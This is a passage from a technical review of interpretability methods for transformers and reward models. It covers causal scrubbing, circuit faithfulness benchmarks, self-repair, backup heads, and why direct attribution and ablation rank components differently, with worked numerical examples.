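The most demanding of these tests comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). A hypothesis in this method has three parts: a graph of the model's actual computation, a smaller graph of the features that the researcher thinks the model computes, and a matching between the nodes of the two. If a component represents only the feature matched to it, its activation should be interchangeable between any two inputs that share the feature. Causal scrubbing makes all such exchanges at once:

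1. Pick a reference input at random and start from the model's output.
2. For each earlier component that feeds the current one and has a matching feature, pick another random input with the same value of that feature. Compute the component's activation by applying steps 2 and 3 to its own inputs, with the new input as the reference.
3. For all the other components that feed the current one, use their activations on one unrelated random input.
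4. Repeat for many reference inputs and compare the average loss with the original model's.

The usual summary is the fraction of performance recovered:

recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_model) / (L_baseline − L_model)

L_baseline is the loss under a hypothesis that explains nothing, for example the loss after shuffling the labels.

A toy reward model has three components. A outputs 1 if a response is correct and 0 otherwise, B does the same for politeness, and the third multiplies their outputs. The labels follow the same rule, so the model's mean squared error is 0. Responses can also be long or short, and all eight combinations of correctness, politeness and length are equally common. Shuffling the labels raises the error to 0.375.

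| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tracks correctness, B tracks politeness | 0 | 100% |
| A tracks correctness, B is irrelevant | 0.25 | 33% |
| A is irrelevant, B tracks politeness | 0.25 | 33% |
| A tracks length, B tracks politeness | 0.25 | 33% |

Under the first hypothesis, a correct and polite reference response gets A's activation from another correct response and B's from another polite one. The correct response might be rude and the polite one might be wrong, but the score is still 1. Under the second hypothesis, B's activation comes from a random response, so the score of a correct response is wrong half the time. The two components recover 33% each when tested alone and 100% when tested together.

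### Brackets and induction heads

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that labels strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Their basic hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether a string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. With added details about how the first two heads get their information, the hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance. With details about the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with both, 72%. More specific hypotheses permit more exchanges, so it is harder for them to pass the test.

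These percentages look better than they should, because the baseline is the loss on shuffled labels, which is very high for a very confident model. Here it was 4.30. The detailed explanation, at 72%, had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from always guessing the proportion of balanced strings. Calling the model "72% explained" would therefore be misleading, though the explanation still captures something, since each mistake adds a lot to a confident model's loss.

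The second test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Mr. Dursley … Mrs. Durs", such a head attends to the token "ley" that followed the earlier "urs" and copies it. In the textbook account, a head in the first layer marks each position with the token before it, and the induction head matches its current token against these marks. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a two-layer model without MLPs. Giving the induction heads unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The recovered fraction is the share of this increase that a hypothesis eliminates.

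Tested separately, the claims about the heads' values, keys and queries recovered 90%, 79% and 51%. All three together recovered 35%. The separate shortfalls add up to 80 points, which would have left only 20%, so the errors must overlap. When the researchers let the match use the last three tokens, along with the average contribution of the other first-layer heads, the joint result rose to 76%. It rose to 86% when they also allowed for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The textbook account was therefore too simple even for this tiny model, although each part recovered more than half when tested alone.

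### Passing for the wrong reasons

A low score is strong evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score is weaker evidence for it. In the toy reward model, suppose every correct response in the dataset were long and every wrong one short. The hypothesis that A tracks length would then recover 100%, because it would permit exactly the same exchanges as the hypothesis that A tracks correctness. Redwood Research lists this as a general limit of the method. It is a serious limit for reward models because correctness, length and tone are often correlated in preference data.

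Errors can also cancel. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a computation that adds up a list of numbers but always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. Under the false hypothesis that this number doesn't matter, causal scrubbing resamples it. Half the time the number stays the same, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time the total falls by 2, which removes the error, and a quarter of the time it rises by 2, which makes the error 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Comparing losses input by input would reveal the problem here.

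An incomplete hypothesis can pass in a similar way. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that has a heuristic and other components that suppress the heuristic where it doesn't apply. On a dataset where the heuristic always applies, the suppressing components only do harm. Scrambling them improves the model and can hide the damage from leaving out something useful. The proposed remedy is to let an adversarial critic make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way hurts the scrubbed model most. The original hypothesis passes only if the scrubbed model still performs well after that change.

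Vague hypotheses also pass more easily. If a researcher matches one node to "sorts the list", the test can't distinguish between sorting algorithms, although they might behave differently on inputs outside the dataset. The method can also be too strict, because it permits only exact matches. If a component represents a continuous quantity, there may be no other input with exactly the same value to exchange with.

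Another limit of causal scrubbing is that it mostly tests what can change without affecting the output. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, the smaller graph only determines which inputs to exchange, and nobody intervenes on it. A stricter test would also check whether an intervention produces a predicted new output. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes such tests. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, then inserting the "no carry" state from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1-8B, such swaps gave the predicted answer 65% of the time with the best method for finding the carry, at the best layer.

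Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. In a later comment on the original post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, called it a solid contribution that mainly produced negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He thinks one reason for the lack of interest is that "it makes your explanations look bad", and he considers that verdict correct. He doubts that anyone has explained a non-toy model very faithfully, and he prefers to judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Others replied that the test had been useful for checking explanations of small models, which is consistent with his doubts about non-toy models.

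### Putting a readout to the test

Most readouts produce a ranking of components, which a researcher has to turn into a hypothesis before testing it. The simplest hypothesis is that only the top k components matter. To test it, the researcher lets those k components run, replaces the output of every other component with its value on another input, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This is a weak form of causal scrubbing because the hypothesis doesn't specify what the retained components compute.

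The standard measure is faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of behaviour such as a logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. For a preference pair, m could be the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Replacing every component in the chosen run with its value from the rejected run gives the rejected response's score, so m(∅) is 0 and f is the share of the gap that remains. If the gap is 4 in the full model and 3 with only the top ten components retained, f is 0.75.

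Direct attribution could fail this test even if its numbers are correct. Suppose the last three MLPs write most of the score gap, using information that attention heads in earlier layers moved to the last token. Attribution ranks the three MLPs first. If the researcher keeps only those MLPs and resamples the heads from the rejected response, the MLPs receive the rejected response's information and write roughly its score, so the gap disappears. Attribution correctly identified the components that wrote the gap, but a circuit also has to contain the components that supplied the information.

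A circuit can be faithful and still omit relevant components. If a model has two interchangeable flattery detectors, a circuit that includes only one of them can still be fully faithful. Arora and colleagues, in their work on neuron circuits, therefore also measure completeness. They replace the circuit, leave everything else running, and look for a score near 0. In the flattery example, the second detector would keep the score high, which would reveal the omission. On a subject-verb agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures. Mueller and colleagues are wary of using completeness routinely, because removing only part of a real circuit often ruins performance.

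### The benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compare methods across four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, the model underlying Nadaf's Skywork reward model. The tasks are the "Mary and John" name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Their circuits consist mainly of edges, where an edge is the part of one component's input that comes from a particular earlier component. They take the highest-scoring edges at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and replace the others with their values on a matched counterfactual prompt. With f_k as the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, the benchmark's two scores are:

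- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫₀¹ f_k dk. Higher is better, and it rewards finding components that help with the task.
- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f_k| dk. Zero is best, and it rewards matching the full model, including components that work against the right answer.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits opposing components may produce a stronger preference for the right answer than the full model does. CMD is therefore better for judging an explanation of a reward model, where an exaggerated preference would be an error.

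Small circuits have little effect on either score, because k runs evenly from 0 to 1 and circuits with less than a tenth of the edges account for only a tenth of that range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% of the edges but everything from 10% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.08, close to the scores of the best methods. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a method's top ten components explain much.

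The table gives CMD for the three combinations of model and task where exact patching was feasible, and the average over all eleven combinations.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, colours | Average of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with mean values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
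| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Information flow routes, which follow the largest contributions backwards through a single run, are the only method in the benchmark that neither performs nor estimates an intervention. They did worse than random scores on three of the eleven combinations and only modestly better on average. Their best result was on arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, with a CMD of 0.22 and a CPR of 0.89, compared with 0.00 and 0.99 for integrated gradients. On the name task in the same model, their CPR was 0.09, below the 0.25 for random scores. The benchmark did not include direct attribution or any of the lenses.

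Exact patching also did surprisingly badly on Qwen, worse than its own approximations. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

### How far the test favours interventions

The benchmark judges every circuit by an intervention, which gives an advantage to methods that measure or estimate the same intervention. The two attribution patching rows show how large this advantage can be. They use the same method with different replacement values, and on GPT-2 Small the CMD rises from 0.03 to 0.29 when the values used to find the circuit don't match the ones used to test it. Mueller and colleagues expected this kind of difference.

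Information flow routes also use less information, because they leave out the counterfactual prompt, which largely defines the task. They therefore can't distinguish components that select between the two names from those that are active on any text. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since attribution patching with mean values still averages 0.19. Relying on unmodified runs isn't itself the problem, since attribution patching does so too.

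Avoiding this bias requires a model whose circuit is already known. The benchmark includes one, a small six-layer model trained to solve the name task with a specified circuit. It scores each method by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the method ranks the true edges above the others. Information flow routes scored 0.71, the same as integrated gradients over inputs. The best method, a version of integrated gradients over activations, scored 0.81, and exact patching scored only 0.28. A score so far below 0.5 means that exact patching tended to rank true edges below false ones, which too few examples alone would hardly explain. This is one unusual model, but the results suggest that the faithfulness scores understate how well a readout can find the connections a model uses.

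### The shared task and unstable circuits

An open competition on the benchmark brought little new evidence about readouts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit entries from three teams, covering eight methods, none of which relied on information flow routes. One team tried adding information flow routes to a combination of methods but dropped them because their results were clearly weaker than the gradient baseline (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). Its final entry averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned pruning mask. This raised the average CPR over three model-task combinations from 1.59 to 1.83 but left the average CMD at 0.03, so its circuits performed the task more strongly without matching the model any better.

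Another team did well on CMD by resampling the training examples and discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign. Such instability is common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on individual name-task prompts and found that the effects varied widely between prompts. Gradient estimates and circuit selection added further variation, so small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits. Méloux et al. recommend repeating the whole procedure on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap. The same check would be just as useful for top-k lists from a readout.

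### Recovery gaps

Faithfulness scores might also rank a worse circuit above a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They then measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually as the share of answers on which the circuit and the model agreed. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the behaviour measure.

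Four automated methods found circuits for four tasks in ordinary language models. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits. A measure unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half, so faithfulness was still informative. The mistakes were mostly small, with an average loss of 1 to 2 percentage points of agreement. When the activations were replaced with zero, faithfulness misranked 38% to 44% of pairs, and the average loss for one of the methods was nearly 12 points.

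Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered inputs that the retained components receive. To test this, they chose 100 clear cases and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per case. In 96 cases, at least one restoration corrected the ranking and did so again on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the altered inputs can cause misranking. Restoring signals doesn't provide a better score, though, because a researcher who didn't already know which circuit was better wouldn't know which restoration to trust.

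Their measure of behaviour also relies on resampling, so it can't reveal errors that resampling causes in both measurements. Some of the misranking comes from comparing two different quantities. A circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still give a different answer when two answers are nearly tied.

### No causal scrubbing of reward models

Nobody appears to have published a causal scrubbing of a reward model, and the benchmark covers only language models. Nadaf compares rankings of single components, which does not show whether the top components from either method would together preserve the model's preferences.

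With only 64 components per model, that experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could keep the top k components by direct attribution, the top k by patching, or a random set of k, and compare how much of the score gap remains at each k. The comparison should use several kinds of replacement value, since they affect the results so much. It should also cover individual preference pairs as well as averages, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. The patching list would have a built-in advantage, so a fairer test would add a reward model with a known mechanism, such as one trained to compute a length bonus in a particular set of components.

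## Why direct contributions and ablation effects rank components differently

A researcher can compute every direct contribution and every ablation effect correctly and still get two different rankings. A made-up reward model with four components shows how:

- E, an early component, writes 0.2 to the score.
- A reads E's output and writes 3, but writes nothing if E is missing.
- M, a late MLP, writes minus half of whatever A wrote, which is normally −1.5.
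- B, a backup, writes 1 if E is intact and A is silent. Otherwise it writes nothing.

The score is 0.2 + 3 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.7. The right half of the table shows the results of removing each component in turn and letting everything downstream change in response.

| Component | Direct contribution | Rank by size | Score without it | Change | Rank by size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | +0.2 | 3 | 0 | −1.7 | 1 |
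| A | +3.0 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 3 |
| M | −1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | +1.5 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1.7 | 0 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.2. E ranks third by direct contribution but first by ablation effect because of its indirect effects. It writes little directly to the score, but A, M and B write nothing without it.

A falls from first to third because later components compensate for most of its loss. M had been cancelling half of A's 3 points, so removing A also removes M's −1.5. B then starts contributing 1, which brings the total recovered to 2.5 of the 3 points. Both responses count as self-repair, although M only stops subtracting.

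B comes last in both rankings, even though it is one reason why removing A lowers the score so little. Removing A and B together lowers the score by 1.5, three times the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

Self-repair changes the ranking of components only when later components restore a larger fraction of some contributions than of others. If they restored 70% of every component's contribution, all the ablation effects would shrink but their order would stay the same, and their correlation with the direct contributions would be 1. Predicting how much the two rankings differ therefore requires knowing how self-repair varies across components, as well as its average size.

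### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of the two measures in a real model. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For every attention layer and MLP, they measured two quantities at the last token:

- the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction, with the normalisation frozen;
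- the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt, using 15 replacements for each prompt.

They expected ablation to have the larger effect, because it removes a layer's direct contribution and may also break later components. But the direct contribution was larger for most layers and prompts, and the two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers. This correlation is across prompts for each layer, rather than across components as in Nadaf's study. It therefore shows that, outside the late layers, a layer's direct contribution is a poor guide to which prompts the layer matters for.

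To find the cause, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct contributions of all later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Many late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top prediction, as M does in the example, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted that prediction was ablated.

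Across all the prompts, the later layers' response matched the lost direct contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how predictable the response was, not how much it restored. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Compensation also varied with depth, so it could reorder a ranking. Early layers, like E, had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The last layers had almost only a direct effect, since few components come after them to compensate. For the layers in between, much of the response came from attention layers at first, but by layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs erasing less. Ranking layers by ablation instead of direct effect would therefore tend to move early layers up and middle layers down.

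McGrath and colleagues point out that ablation alone can't distinguish complete erasure from complete self-repair. Suppose a component writes u. In complete erasure, a later component always writes the negative of what the first one wrote, so the output is 0 whether or not the first is ablated. In complete self-repair, the later component writes u only when the first is ablated, so the output is u either way. The total effect is zero in both cases, but the first component's contribution normally reaches the output only in self-repair.

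### Backup heads and negative heads

Wang and colleagues had already found self-repair among single attention heads, in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the "Mary and John" task. When they removed the three name mover heads, the logit difference hardly changed. They then looked for the heads that now had the most direct influence on it and called the top eight backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the repeated name. "Backup" therefore describes how a head responds to a removal, and the head may do something else when nothing has been removed.

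They guessed that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. But DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model without dropout and the Hydra effect still appeared, so the effect doesn't require dropout.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and the margin for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs during the removal, the margin fell by another 0.57, which shows that the backups' response reduces the removal's effect on the output.

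Neither ranking in the worked example would find B, and the same happened with the real backup heads. The best score that the researchers could compute from the intact model identified them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.665, not far above chance. They did much better by measuring how much a head's ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone:

growth = (effect of removing the head, with the name movers already removed) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

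In the worked example, B's growth after removing A is 1 − 0 = 1. Ranking GPT-2's heads by their growth after removing the three name movers gave an area of 0.941. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depth, the area was only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

Ranking heads by how much each one's direct contribution changed after the removal was simpler and did even better, at 0.971. This method requires knowing which output direction matters. In a reward model that direction is w_r, so the method should carry over easily.

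The circuit also contains two negative heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the more important one does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it appeared before. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This mechanism accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

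Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any head taking over a missing function. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to the two negative heads and found that the backup heads use a different mechanism. Both kinds of response in the worked example, M's and B's, therefore occur in the same small circuit.

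### When direct attribution credits erased output

In these cases a component had a real direct contribution that ablation understated. Erasure can also make a direct contribution misleading. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer language model. To track how much of the head's output b remains in a later residual-stream state a, they used the projection ratio:

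PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means the early head's output is fully present along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains there. The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the early head's output. When the researchers subtracted the early head's output from what these heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the third-layer heads were reacting to that output rather than writing in the opposite direction regardless of it.

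Direct attribution counts the early head and the heads that erase its output as separate contributors, often with large values of opposite sign. Across 30 text samples, the two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts for which direct attribution would wrongly credit the early head. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Direct attribution showed the early head contributing more to "bottom" than to "top". But its contribution stayed the same when they fed it unrelated text, so it could not have been using the sentence to choose the word. The same test sharply changed the contributions of the heads that direct attribution ranked highest.

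The experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, because it covers one head in a very small model and the researchers chose words that matched what that head writes anyway. The problem would also mostly disappear in a preference pair, because a constant contribution to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Erasure would still be misleading if the erased signal differed between the two responses, as a signal for length might.

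### Self-repair from normalisation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether single heads are repaired on ordinary text as well. They replaced each head's output in several model families with its output on unrelated text, and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

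Many heads in later layers showed partial repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token, from almost none to enough to raise the logit above its original value. One head in Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect with no clear relation to the effect of removing it. This variation makes it hard to correct for self-repair with a single factor.

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, although no attention layer or MLP reads their output. The only thing left to react is the final normalisation. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

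Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in the divisor offsets nearly 40% of the loss because it scales up the other contributions to the token's logit.

The divisor tends to shrink when a head that strongly supports the right token is ablated, because the head's output usually points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. On the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

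This follows from arithmetic and depends on the choice of ablation, so calling it a backup mechanism would be a stretch. But normalisation doesn't explain the backup heads in the name task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, freezing the normalisation divisor raised the area under the curve for finding those heads from 0.941 to 0.983, mainly by removing the apparent growth of unrelated heads.

Much of the repair in the last MLP comes from a few neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, they found that on over 40% of the tokens tested, the strongest of the MLP's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

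Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. They are less worried about its effect on the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will usually stand out even if ablation understates their importance. This is a reasonable argument for trusting a list of the top few components, but a weaker one for trusting a full ranking, where small differences decide most of the order.

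### Compensation as a fixed coupling

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. In this account, some later parts of the model always work against an earlier signal. Ablation shows what happens when that signal changes, and does not switch anything on.

One study tested whether four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, could tell true statements from false ones. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one attribute. The study found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons in each model. Giving these neurons the values they have on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin for the right verdict.

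Any value v that a researcher gives a core neuron can then be expressed as a dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is halfway between the neuron's normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron is at 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then m is 4 and Δ is −4, so setting the neuron to zero to remove its effect is a dose of −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does.

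At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later directions contributed to the verdict. A direction here is a fixed vector that a neuron, or one piece of an attention head, adds to the residual stream. To measure its contribution, they gave the direction its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of direction r was close to a straight line:

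E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The term own_r is what the direction contributes regardless of the core, and γ_r is the strength of its coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if γ_r is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ_r is positive, meaning that it passes the signal on. Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

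They also compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which each direction reads the residual stream. Closer alignment was associated with stronger coupling in all four models (Spearman correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so the weights alone partly predict the strength of the compensation.

In the worked example, M is a counterweight, since it always writes minus half of A. B looks like a switch, but it would also write 0 normally and 1 after the removal of A if it followed the rule 1 − A/3 whenever E is intact. Fully ablating A would therefore give the same result in both cases. Halving A would give different results, because the score would fall by 0.75 if B is a switch and by 0.25 if it responds in proportion.

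The evidence from the name task mostly favours a proportional response. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups' response grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers. The backups were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 logits.

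That last figure is also a reason to be careful with the word "opposition". A direction counts as a counterweight because of its slope, so it can still support the right answer in the normal model. The backup heads did, though less strongly than after the removal. The word fits the negative heads and the erasing MLPs better, because they oppose the right answer even in the normal model.

A third set of measurements shows how much this distinction matters. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the gap between the two measures exactly:

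loss at the output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − response of other components − effect of normalisation

When the top ten of these heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model offset 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Copy-suppression heads supplied only about a third of this, 0.32 logits, by suppressing less. They normally subtract 0.41 logits, so that is the most they could have restored this way. The other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalisation the remaining 0.14. The 0.51 is a net figure, so some of it may come from other components that also stopped opposing the answer.

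The dose account has limits. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one answer position, and the line flattens beyond a dose of −1. They chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. They also acknowledge that many smooth responses would look straight over such a short range.

The account could explain why Rushing and Nanda saw so much noise, since a standard ablation gives a different dose on every prompt. This would be hard to test on ordinary text, where a sentence has no matched partner to define the dose. The role of normalisation also differed. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to it, perhaps because replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar statement need not shrink the residual stream.

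### What the dose account changes about the rankings

If compensation is a fixed coupling, it operates on ordinary inputs as well as during ablations. In the proportional version of the worked example, each unit of A adds 1 to the score directly but removes ½ through M and ⅓ through B, for a net effect of ⅙. A's 3 units therefore add 0.5 points, and ablating A lowers the score by the same amount. Ranking A third is then correct if the ranking is meant to show how much the score depends on A, and self-repair is no reason to dismiss the ablation result.

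If B is a switch, the same ablation is misleading. While A is active, each unit of it contributes ½ a point, so ordinary changes in A have three times the effect that the ablation suggests. B turns on only when A is completely inactive, which may never happen in normal use.

Direct attribution correctly reports that A writes 3 in both versions. It would be wrong only as a measure of influence, because it treats M's −1.5 as independent of A. The dose account therefore makes the ablation ranking, but not the direct one, more credible as a measure of influence.

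But it also weakens rankings from standard ablations, because these give different components different doses. Zero ablation gives the neuron with values of 6 and 2 a dose of −2. It would give a neuron with values of 10 and 8 a dose of −9, so that neuron could rank higher simply because its dose was stronger. Replacing each component's value with its value from a matched input gives every component a dose of −1. A preference pair provides such an input, but its two responses usually differ in more than one way, so the dose no longer refers to a single signal.

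The total effect is not the right quantity for every purpose. A researcher who wants to know which component writes a flattery signal to the reward head needs the direct contribution, even if something else would write the signal if that component were removed. Someone who plans to delete a component needs the effect of that particular deletion, however large an intervention it is.

### Both measures on the same model

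The size of the gap between the two measures also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed roughly 0.8 logits to the correct name in each of six Pythia models and tested the effect on 2,000 new sentences. In the three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the margin for the correct name rose slightly on average. In the three larger models, it fell by 54% to 68% of the removed contribution.

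Part of the reason is that larger models had less suppression to release. The copy-suppression heads normally subtracted about 25% of the final margin at 410 million parameters and about 5% at 12 billion. The largest model still had backup heads. After the removal, its other attention heads added a net 0.07 logits, but holding selected backup heads at their normal outputs increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel in larger models.

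Self-repair may matter in an 8-billion-parameter reward model. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration at 7 billion parameters, roughly twice what Gupta and colleagues found in the Pythia model of nearly the same size. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers and tested factual recall, so the type of component and the task may matter as much as model size.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tests models on finding an answer in a long text. Some heads add to the answer's logit using information from the relevant passage, while others add just as much using information from elsewhere. Ablating the first group sharply reduced answer quality, but ablating the second did no more damage than ablating random heads. The size of a head's direct contribution was therefore a poor guide to its importance unless the researchers also knew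 where its information came from.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides a counterexample in its appendix, which reports strong agreement between direct attribution and ablation for individual heads on everyday reasoning problems. It measures agreement with a Pearson correlation, which a few heads with very large effects can dominate, so the two methods could still rank the many weaker heads differently. Even so, the result shows that direct attribution can be a good substitute for ablation on some tasks, and that it is worth comparing the two on a sample before relying on attribution alone.

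Direct attribution and patching can also rank a component differently because it does the same thing on every input. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, had Llama-3-8B choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam." Direct attribution showed that several attention layers, including layers 2, 3 and 8, pushed towards "unable" whichever word was right. Patching between two sentences can't detect a push that is the same in both. When they patched at the last token, the early layers had little effect and the answer flipped only around layer 15. They did not calculate a rank correlation. On preference pairs, a constant push would cancel out of the attributions too.

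Running both methods on one model doesn't allow a direct comparison if they rank different things. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to classify elliptic curves from a sequence of 128 numbers, then used direct attribution to rank components and patching to rank positions in the sequence. The patching results did show that attention, another readout, was unreliable. In the model Konda examined most closely, the 11th number received more attention than almost any other but was not among the ten with the largest patching effects, while the 31st had the largest effect and received almost no attention.

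UNPACK, the readout by Chen and colleagues that also counts what later components read, agrees most closely with ablation. Its rank correlation with ablation damage was 0.86 to 0.96 for connections into later MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for connections into later attention layers, where the ablation can also change which tokens those layers attend to. This suggests that indirect effects are a large part of what direct attribution misses, and that a good readout can recover many of them when attention patterns stay roughly the same.

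## The measured disagreement in two reward models

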